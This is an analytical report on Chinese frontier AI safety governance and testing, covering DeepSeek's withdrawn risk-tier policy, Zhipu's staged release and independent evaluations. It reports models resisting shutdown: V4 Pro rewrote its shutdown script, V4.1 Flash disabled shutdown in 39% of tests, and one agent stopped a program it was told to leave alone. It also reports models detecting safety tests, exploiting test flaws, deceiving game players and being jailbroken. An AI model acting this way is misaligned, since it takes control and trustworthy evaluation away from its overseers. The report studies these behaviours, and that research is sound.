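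### A tester that also builds models

Neither report lists any of Shanghai AI Laboratory's own models among those tested. This avoids a conflict of interest, but readers cannot compare the lab's models with those of Alibaba or OpenAI, or see whether the lab would hold back a model of its own that reached the yellow zone.

The lab's skill in training models helped it as a tester, because both the deception experiment and the defence against persuasion required additional training. But the lab could, perhaps without noticing, choose tests that its own kind of model does well on, or set the risk thresholds where they would not interfere with its plans.

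Outsiders can check some of this because the lab has released DeepSafe, a toolkit with more than 25 datasets that includes benchmarks from its frontier risk work. A rival can rerun those tests and dispute the results. But developers can train on published tests, so the lab would need to keep some questions secret for scores to remain meaningful. Someone outside the lab should use those questions to test the lab's own models.

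Concordia AI is a possible candidate, but it has a different conflict of interest because it accepts commissions from developers. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance, regardless of the outcome, and could not revise or veto the findings. Similar terms would suit a test of Shanghai AI Laboratory's models, although Concordia AI would be judging the organisation it wrote the framework with.

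Zhou Bowen, who directs the lab and chairs WG9, co-wrote the February 2026 report. His roles give the framework an unusually direct route into national standards. If its thresholds become part of a Chinese standard, the lab could end up helping to set them, testing companies against them and having to meet them itself.

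## What Chinese developers commit to and publish

Thresholds like Shanghai AI Laboratory's can hold back a release only if a developer adopts them. Chinese developers have made public safety promises since 2024. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 is far more detailed than the earlier promises, but the company removed it from its website within a day.

### The promises of 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

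Zhipu appears to have missed that deadline. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published commitment to take specified measures if its models reach specified levels of dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including the South Korean company Naver, but none from China. Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, *Indicator Risk Governance*, names policies for five Western developers but none for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

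In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by AIIA, CAICT's industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support frontier safety research. The promises already mattered because some Chinese models were close to the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted the following month that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

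The AIIA commitments are easier to keep than the Seoul ones because they set no level of risk that would stop a release. A company could red-team a model, learn that it gives useful advice on nerve agents, release it anyway and still have kept its promise to test. CAICT later promised to verify the commitments, but this helps outsiders little because CAICT names so few of the models it tests.

### DeepSeek's results in Nature

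DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and published detailed safety results that September in a paper in *Nature*. The company added safety information after comments from the journal's reviewers. Those comments led it to disclose more than its industry's own commitments had.

The tests included 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found the service considerably safer with the company's external filter. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce plans for explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. Anyone with the weights could also weaken the model's protections through further training.

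These admissions were candid, but they came eight months late for people who had downloaded R1. The download did not include the filter, so they had been running the less safe version. The published tests mostly measured harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks, and did not cover how much R1 would help someone build a weapon or whether it would resist being shut down.

That September, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks but had not released the results.

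### The systemic risk policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic or frontier risks. In the opening, quoted in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company refers to growing evidence that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had published its outside assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

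The document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), though users had saved copies. DeepSeek may have removed it to correct the text or because it was reconsidering the policy. Until DeepSeek republishes the document or explains the removal, it is uncertain whether the company will follow the rules described below, which it announced on 3 December.

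The policy covers four risk areas:

- Cyberattacks, chiefly a model's ability to carry out large-scale attacks.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning that a model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model uses persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people or important decision-makers.
- Loss of control, which covers self-replication, self-improvement, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

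赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that the last area also includes a model creating or improving other AI systems by itself. DeepSeek's list of things to test before a release therefore includes the self-accelerating trend that TC260 warns about.

#### Three questions and two release channels

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. For example, testers might find that a model can write a convincing false progress report when asked, then check whether it writes one unprompted after failing at a task.

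DeepSeek assesses hosted services and open weights separately, and approval for one does not count as approval for the other. This is because DeepSeek can filter requests, watch for abuse and quickly tighten the rules on its own website and API, but none of these protections comes with downloaded weights.

Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas with the service's protections switched off. This is the most useful test in the policy because the tested model is much closer to what a downloader will have. But the test could still understate the danger, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and DeepSeek warned in *Nature* that further training can weaken them.

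#### The tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed models available through an API. This comparison determines its tier in each risk area. The model's overall ranking does not affect the tier, since a model with mediocre average scores could still be one of the best at hacking.

| Tier | The model's position in a risk area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
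|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model must pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and meet three further conditions |
| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | The red-line analysis must show a safety margin, recorded internally, and the ethics committee must approve |

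*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists the three conditions for L2. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prioritize those that still work after release. It must complete the test without guardrails and consider releasing the model in stages. It must also get explicit approval from its AI ethics committee.

#### The red-line analysis

For the red-line analysis, DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework, which has five red lines across these four areas. The analysts apply the framework's E-T-C method to each threat.

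They also have to judge how likely and how severe each harm is and where their uncertainty comes from. They record both the model's marginal contribution to the risk and its cumulative contribution, which can differ widely after a series of small releases. If each of ten releases makes an attacker 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, each increase is small, but together they raise the attacker's chances by about 63% (1.05^10).

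If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Removal is the hardest of these to verify, because a model that appears to have lost an ability may regain it with a little extra training.

DeepSeek sets no numerical limits for any of this and relies on expert judgement, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out. It also does not commit to publishing the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. Outsiders would learn that DeepSeek had found the margin sufficient, but might not learn its size or how it was measured.

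#### The ethics committee

The ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the release of open weights at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, with one chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. This should make it harder for a product manager with a launch date to pressure a tester. But the committee also includes members of the model and product teams, along with managers who may want the launch just as much. If the committee had exactly one member from each of the seven groups and decided by simple majority, it could approve a release over the objections of its safety, legal and policy members.

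A permanent outside member with a veto would be a stronger check, as would a rule requiring the committee to publish any dissent. But requiring a named body's approval is still better than deciding informally, because someone can later ask its members why they agreed.

#### Other safeguards and the model card

DeepSeek's protections start with screening and filtering the training data, followed by further training on human-labelled examples. The hosted service adds external guardrails. For open weights, the remaining protections are mostly documentation and licence terms that forbid harmful uses. After release, DeepSeek follows published research and reports about its models and takes complaints from users.

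The policy could also make DeepSeek publish more. Every new general-purpose model is to come with a model card, which should confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the reasons for the release. If DeepSeek does this, readers will no longer have to wait eight months for results, as they did with R1.

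### How a rival's release changes the tier

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that solves 60 of 100 tasks on a private hacking test. The best open-weight model solves 50 and the best closed one 75. The new model is therefore at L2 for cyberattacks. In the other three areas it is weaker than existing open-weight models, so it is at L1. These scores are invented, and real assessors would use more than one test.

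DeepSeek could approve the hosted service first, with a filter that blocks requests for working attacks. Approving the weights would take longer, even with good results in the other three areas, because the cyber tier alone triggers the extra steps. Analysts would have to ask whether the criminal gang in the water company example could use an unfiltered copy to cut off a city's supply. The committee might then approve a staged release, starting with a few security firms.

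While those firms are trying the model, a rival publishes the weights of a model that solves 65 tasks.

| Situation | Best open-weight model | DeepSeek's model | Best closed model | Cyber tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 50 | 60 | 75 | L2 |
| After the rival's release | 65 | 60 | 75 | L1 |

DeepSeek's model is now at L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could publish the weights after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. The model's capabilities have not changed since the week before. Similarly, a model that solves 78 tasks drops from L3 to L2 if a closed rival that solves 85 becomes available through an API.

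These changes will be frequent. On 4 December, the day TechNode published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it also reported that Alibaba had opened a new Qwen4 model and that MiniMax had launched its M4. Most releases will not set a new record in hacking or biology, but DeepSeek will have to keep checking whether any do.

Chance differences in scores could also put a model in the wrong level. On a test of 100 tasks, a model exactly as good as the best open-weight one would score lower nearly half the time and be classified as L1. DeepSeek could prevent this by treating any model within the margin of error as L2.

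The most capable closed models are even harder to measure, because outsiders can usually test them only with refusals and filters in place, which makes them look weaker than they are. Underestimating them is the safer error, because DeepSeek's own model would then reach L3 sooner.

### Added risk and rising thresholds

The argument for judging a model against its rivals is that withholding it may achieve little. If the gang can already download a model that solves 65 tasks, it has little reason to want one that solves 60. Keeping the weaker model private would still hurt researchers who want to study it and defenders who need to run it inside their own networks. DeepSeek argues more broadly that openness has value and is not itself the risk. Comparing models is also easier than estimating harm.

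But a weaker model can add risk. Suppose the 60 tasks that DeepSeek's model solves include 10 of the 35 that the rival's model fails. A gang with both models can then solve 75 tasks, as many as with the best closed model. The weaker model might also run on a cheap computer, or have refusals that are easier to remove. A single score for each risk area doesn't show these differences.

The more serious objection is that the thresholds rise as developers compete, so the least cautious of the leading developers sets the standard for everyone behind it. Each follower can truthfully argue that its release changes little, while the models that anyone can download keep getting more dangerous.

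DeepSeek's policy partly answers this objection. A model at L2 or L3 has to stay below red lines that do not depend on what rivals release, and DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The weak point is L1, which requires no red-line analysis. If a company with no safety policy kept releasing open-weight models slightly better at hacking than DeepSeek's, DeepSeek could follow just behind it for years without analysing that risk against a red line. DeepSeek could address this by requiring the analysis at L1 as well once the best open-weight model is close to a red line.

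The thresholds could also become stricter if the leading developers slowed down. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safety work. If developers of closed frontier models paused while DeepSeek kept improving, DeepSeek's models would reach L3 sooner, and it would then have to show a safety margin or keep the weights private.

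### Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu had already faced this decision with GLM-5.3, whose weights it temporarily withheld in August 2026 because of the cybersecurity risk. The model outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, which would suggest L3 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's later rules, though one benchmark might not be enough to determine the level.

Zhipu's delay is the best example so far of a Chinese developer giving up some openness for safety, and it is closer to the spirit of the Seoul commitments than anything in the company's earlier record. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell what result made Zhipu hesitate or what would have made it keep the weights private permanently. Withholding weights can also increase revenue, because customers who cannot download a model have to pay for the hosted version. Zhipu's safety concern may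 well have been sincere, but it would be easier to believe if the company had set a threshold in advance.

Delaying the release of a model's weights protects people only if someone uses the time to fix flaws. If the maintainers of the affected programs could fix 50 flaws a week, they would need about 48 weeks to fix the 2,383 in Zhipu's ledger that are still secret. A delay of a month or two would let them deal with the worst flaws, but someone with the weights could then look for the rest.

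### Other developers and the case for a duty

Other Chinese developers had published less about how they would handle a dangerous model, at least according to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's document as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight releases. Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax face similar choices and could copy most of DeepSeek's policy.

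*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) recommends that China require frontier developers to maintain a safety policy and test for catastrophic risks. It argues that these policies fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing emergency response system. The disappearance of DeepSeek's document strengthens the case for a requirement, because a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient but would at least have to tell the regulator if the policy were required by law.

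刘 doubts whether companies will strictly enforce their promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 程 asks more practical questions, such as whether DeepSeek will keep testing without guardrails and how it will measure a safety margin. The next DeepSeek model at L2 or above should provide some evidence on both.

### How often developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted 857 releases by nine companies and found a published safety result for only 31 of them, or 3.6%. The companies published results at or before launch for nine releases, about 1% of the total, and later for the other 22, as with R1.

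Some of the 857 may be smaller or slightly altered versions of the same model, which would make the percentage misleadingly low. But even if each of the 31 results also covered four related releases, the total would be 155, or 18%. A company choosing a model on launch day would still usually have had no safety result from the developer.

The count is good evidence of what developers disclose but weak evidence of what they test, because companies that file chatbots with the CAC do not have to publish their safety assessments, and CAICT's results are mostly anonymous. A developer might also keep its results private because they are embarrassing, because they would show attackers which jailbreaks work, or because no customer has asked for them.

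Some of the other 826 releases may therefore have had thorough tests, and others none. The lack of published information is unfair to careful developers, because customers can't tell them from careless ones. It also makes promises such as AIIA's to red-team before release almost impossible to check.

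## Independent safety tests of Chinese models

Outside testers can provide some of the results that developers do not publish. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so testers can download them, and developers also sell API access. In autumn 2026, two Beijing groups published long safety reports on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek paid for one report and had no part in the other, yet both groups found that the model they tested often disabled a script meant to shut it down.

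### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August 2026, and Concordia AI published its assessment of the model on 25 November. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fixed fee but did not help design the tests, run them or interpret the results. The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, including 16 of capability, 13 of propensity and 7 of resistance to attack, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

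The testers used "black-box" methods, sending requests through an API and studying the responses without examining the model's internal workings. They tested the model with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with its April predecessor and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They also checked the logs for refusals that could understate the model's capabilities and shortcuts that could overstate them. They found few actual shortcuts, but the model sometimes tried to look up answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

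| Area | Main result for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical risks | Has substantial knowledge, but is not the strongest model on hard reasoning or hazardous compounds |
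| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, but often rewrote shutdown scripts |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open-weight model. It would therefore be at L1, the lowest tier, in every area under the policy that DeepSeek announced a week later.

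Le Monde Informatique notes that the biological results do not show the model could help at every stage of developing a weapon. This is only partly reassuring, because a group with some trained members might need help at just one stage, such as working out why an experiment keeps failing.

The worst results came from jailbreaks. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around refusals, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The smallest gain made up for less than half of the loss in that area. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

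DeepSeek stopped offering the model through its API ten weeks before the assessment came out. From 14 September, it sent every request for V4 Pro to a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). The results with DeepSeek's guardrails on therefore describe a service that was no longer available, but the results without them still apply to anyone who runs the downloaded weights.

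The finding that V4 Pro trailed its rivals at hacking may not apply to its replacement, V4.1 Flash, either. DeepSeek's self-reported score for V4.1 Flash on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, is 88.1, higher than that of any rival with a listed score, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

### What the shutdown test can show

Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes a test in which the model was given a task in a working environment containing a script that would switch the model off once the task was done. The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In one case without guardrails, it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

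As Faisal points out, the public summary does not give the number of cases, the prompts or the model's permissions. The strength of the comparison depends on the number of cases. If there were 25 of each kind, the model rewrote the script 10 times without guardrails and 3 times with them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. With 250 of each kind, chance would very rarely produce the same difference in rates.

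The test shows that the model can find a shutdown script, understand what it does and change it, so operators should not rely on a shutdown script that V4 Pro can edit. But the testers chose situations in which resistance was possible and easy to see, so 40% can't be taken as the share of ordinary jobs in which the model would resist being switched off.

The result is also little evidence of motive, and Faisal reports that the researchers warn against reading it as intent. A model that training has strongly rewarded for finishing tasks may treat anything that would stop it as an obstacle, even if it has no goal of staying on. The script fails either way, but a clear order to allow shutdown should mostly solve the problem if the model is only trying to keep working, and should help much less if it puts its own survival first.

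### Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, compared how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 behaved with and without such an order. It ran 34 evaluations of how an agent built on the model behaves, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek released the model on 17 October 2026, and in the following week it was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models.

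When the testers only warned the model that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When they explicitly told it to allow shutdown, it still disabled the software in 2%. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) gives a range of 2% to 2.56% for the second figure. One case in 39 is 2.56%, so some samples may have been small.

The large drop suggests that over-eagerness explains most of the resistance. Palisade Research's tests of OpenAI's o3 included an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, so o3's 7% should be compared with DeepSeek's 2%, not its 39%.

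Fangcun's tests also suggest that instructions alone are not a reliable safeguard. During a long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although the testers had told it not to interfere with that program. The group concluded that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

| | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
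| Number of evaluations | 36 | 34 |
| DeepSeek's payment | Fixed in advance | None |
| Disabled or rewrote the shutdown script | 40% | 39% |
| Rate with a countermeasure | 12% (guardrails) | 2% (explicit instruction) |

Each group judged the newer model it tested safer overall than its predecessors, but warned that the model often seemed to know it was being tested. The two groups' shutdown rates are strikingly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they tested different models, so some of the match must be luck. Both groups also probably adapted the same public test, in which case their results may share its faults.

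One possible fault in Fangcun's test is that a careful agent has good reasons to ignore some shutdown messages. An attacker could hide a false one in an email, just as the thief in the office example hid a change of bank account in an invoice. *ShutdownMod* (2026) therefore gives the agent a way to verify a signature on the request. It inserts the request partway through recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks and records the response. The tests covered seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Agents' reasons for not complying included the importance of the task and doubts about who had sent the request. Only the first is clearly a safety problem. Agents may disobey a bare warning like Fangcun's for either reason, which would make the 39% harder to interpret.

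### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

An assessment of one model goes out of date quickly, so Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as China's first third-party platform of its kind. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

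For each area, the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score, and combines them into a risk index. Capability benchmarks include hacking puzzles and questions about laboratory procedures. Safety benchmarks measure, for example, how often the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. A model with high capability and low safety gets the highest index.

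The simplest formula that works this way, with both scores out of 100, is:

risk index = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

The platform's own calculation may weight the scores differently, but the simple version shows how such an index behaves. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Index as released | Index with all safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 8 | 80 |
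| B | 40 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

Model A is twice as capable as Model B, but its index is less than half of B's because A refuses nearly all harmful requests. If someone removes the safeguards, A's index rises above B's, so the capability score is a better guide than the index to the worst misuse of open-weight models.

In the year before the first report, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure is a running maximum, it cannot fall even if most new models become safer. The indices of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Those of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose and then fell in the three misuse areas, while that of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biological risks. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but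 about equally safe, the imbalance that the AI-45° Law warns against. In one test, 35% of models refused fewer than half of the harmful biological questions.

With version 2.0 in August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. An index can rise that much without a similar rise in capability. Under the simple formula, it would triple from 5 to 15 if a model's capability score rose from 50 to 75 and its safety score fell from 90 to 80. Policymakers would need the two scores separately to know whether to worry more about what models can do or about their safeguards.

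### ForesightSafety Bench

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has built a much broader test. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) divides AI safety into 94 dimensions under 20 headings. Seven headings cover fundamental safety, such as privacy, hate speech and risky behaviour by agents. Five cover newer concerns: robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks. The other eight cover fields of use, such as healthcare and finance.

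The institute tested 22 models, first with ordinary prompts and then with five kinds of jailbreak. Claude models were the safest, and DeepSeek and GPT models were as safe or nearly as safe. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less stable under attack, and some Llama models that had seemed safe with ordinary prompts gave harmful answers at least several times as often when jailbroken. The attacks sometimes made Claude models safer, perhaps because a jailbreak can be conspicuous enough for the model to detect.

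Nearly all the models did well in tests on harmful content and the eight fields of use, but much worse in those on agents, scientific research, robots, manipulation and existential risks. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have long trained models against the older and better-defined harms. Agents showed "goal fixation", continuing a task despite commands from humans trying to intervene, which fits the later shutdown results. In research settings, models could reveal restricted knowledge in response to ordinary questions, and in games they deceived other players without being told to.

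The contrast is a problem for anyone relying on the filing test, since GB/T 45654-2025 mostly covers the kind of content that models already handle well. It also makes overall rankings misleading, because a model could rank near the top for handling hate speech and medical questions properly and still fail to stop when told to.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was less safe than the standard V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues take this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, but the evidence is weaker than they imply because DeepSeek may have given Speciale less safety training. A fairer test would compare the two versions after the same safety training.

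### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model acts in them roughly as it would elsewhere. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could recognise a safety test and change their responses (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

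Neo Research adapted a misalignment test from Anthropic. It placed each model in a fictional situation that seemed to threaten the model's goals or continued operation, then examined whether the model treated the situation as an evaluation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on this measure, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's summary of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not better alignment. If they are right, models will get better at recognising tests as their reasoning improves.

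Later figures are broadly consistent with this, though the tests differ too much to compare properly. Faisal reports that 80% of the runs without guardrails in Concordia AI's shutdown test showed signs of awareness. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined 2,544 runs by Kimi K3 and found that the model referred to the evaluation set-up in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 also reasoned about a "grader" when there was none.

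*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that covers both chat and robot control, compared how often V4.1 Flash suspected it was being tested in hazardous and harmless episodes. It did so in 39% of hazardous episodes and 31% of harmless ones, so the danger in a task can explain only a small part of its suspicion. The rate ranged from 9% to 61% across groups of hazardous tasks.

| Model | Test | Runs with signs of awareness |
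|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Neo Research's misalignment test | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Neo Research's misalignment test | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Neo Research's misalignment test | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Shutdown test without guardrails | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Hazardous chat and robot tasks | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Harmless chat and robot tasks | 31% |

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 30% of runs when it believes the situation is real, but in only 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of runs, the tester will measure a rate of 15%, half the true figure. If the next version suspects a test in 80% of runs, the measured rate will fall to 10%, and the new version will look safer even though it behaves the same in real use. Both DeepSeek reports found the newer model safer than its predecessors, and this effect could explain part of that improvement.

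The shutdown figures are harder to correct because they could be too high or too low. A model that suspects a test may behave well to pass it, or may treat the script as a puzzle that the tester wants it to solve. If Concordia AI's 40% and 80% refer to the same runs, the model showed signs of awareness in at least half of the runs in which it rewrote the script. In the fifth of all runs with no such signs, it could have rewritten the script every time or never. Publishing the rate for those runs separately would make the result much more informative, and Fangcun AI could do the same for its 39%.

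Awareness affects the larger benchmarks too. Many questions in the monitoring platform and ForesightSafety Bench are public, so models may have been trained on them and may give safer answers to them than to similar questions from users. If awareness raised a model's safety score from 60 to 80, the simple formula would halve its risk index. Capability scores could be too low if a model deliberately underperforms, a behaviour that TC260 describes in version 3.0 of its framework.

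The jailbreak results are the most reliable, because working instructions for an attack are just as dangerous even if the model identified the prompt as a test. In general, results from these tests that show unsafe behavior are more trustworthy than those that show safe behavior, though the shutdown figures are a partial exception.

Testers usually detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its written reasoning, so they miss any suspicion that the model does not write down. If the model's weights are open, they can also look for signs of suspicion in its internal activity. Neither group that reported on DeepSeek did this, since both worked through an API.

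### Payment, access and publication

Concordia AI received a fixed fee, so it earned nothing extra for a favourable verdict on V4 Pro. It may still hope for more commissions, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Fangcun AI took no funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek, which gives it a stronger claim to independence in this case. But according to Stan, it worked with Tencent and another safety firm, Alice, in November 2026 to test Tencent's Hy4 model before release. It may therefore face similar pressures if it later wants to criticise Tencent.

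The paid and unpaid testers reported almost the same shutdown rate, so there is no sign that DeepSeek's payment biased that result in the company's favor. Concordia AI also published the jailbreak results, which are arguably more embarrassing.

Testers' access limits what they can find and when. Anyone could download V4 Pro's weights and test the model after training it not to refuse, but only a developer can grant access before release. The V4 Pro assessment came out 15 weeks after the model, whereas Hy4 was tested before launch, when a bad result could have delayed it.

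Relying on an API also makes results hard to reproduce. After DeepSeek retired V4 Pro, requests for that model went to V4.1 Flash instead. A researcher who then requested V4 Pro to reproduce the report's 12% figure would have tested a different model, perhaps without noticing.

AsiaOne calls Fangcun's report an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun needed only a public API to produce the report and did not need DeepSeek's approval to publish it. Like Concordia AI, Fangcun named the model that had its worst results, so customers can act on them. CAICT did not do this in its 2025 tests of coding models.

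Developers who commission tests may also leave bad results unpublished. DeepSeek gave up its veto over the V4 Pro findings, but another developer could commission a test privately, get a shutdown rate of 70% and never disclose it. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they begin. Similarly, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4 so that it could not pick tests to suit the results. Chinese developers and their testers could announce each commission when they sign the contract, so that people would notice if the report never came out.

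## Comparison with American, British and European assessment

China's filing system lets officials block a public chatbot before launch, but the test it relies on hardly covers frontier risks. The European Union and California name those risks in their rules and leave most of the testing to developers. The American and British governments also test for frontier risks, and developers in their countries take part voluntarily.

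### The six questions

| Regime | Subject of the tests | Stage | Tester | Threshold | Published | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing test | Illegal and offensive content, bias, privacy | Before public launch | Provider or its agency, then the CAC | 90% clean answers | List of approved services | The CAC can withhold approval |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Before release and at set points in the model's life | Developer, often with outside testers | Developer's own risk tiers | Summaries where needed | More safeguards; the European Commission can fine or restrict |
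| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Before release and during internal use | Developer | Developer's own | Safety framework and summary of results | Fine for breaking the law or the framework |
| CAISI | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry | Before release by agreement; Chinese models after release | US government | None fixed | Reports on Chinese models | No automatic effect |
| UK AI Security Institute | The same, plus loss of control | Before and after release, by agreement | British government | None fixed | Selected results | No automatic effect |
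| Frontier safety policies | Dangerous capabilities the developer lists | During development and before release | Developer | Developer's own | Policy and usually a report on each model | Extra safeguards or delay |

Of these jurisdictions, only China requires an official to accept a test result before the public can use a model. But a model that gives good advice on nerve agents can still pass the Chinese filing test. California requires developers to check for that ability, but lets them decide what level of it is unacceptable.

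The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is binding. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers of models with "systemic risk" can show they meet the Act's duties by following the Code or by other means. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it covers Chinese developers that offer such models in Europe. The Code's four risks closely match the four areas in DeepSeek's withdrawn policy, which also used the term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may have had European customers in mind.

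Under the Code, a developer divides each risk into tiers of measurable capability. At least one tier must be above anything its models have reached, and the developer estimates when a model might pass the highest tier so that authorities can prepare. The developer then runs lighter tests at "trigger points", such as when a model has had a set amount of training or is opened to a wider group of users. The Act as adopted allowed the Commission to fine these developers from August 2026.

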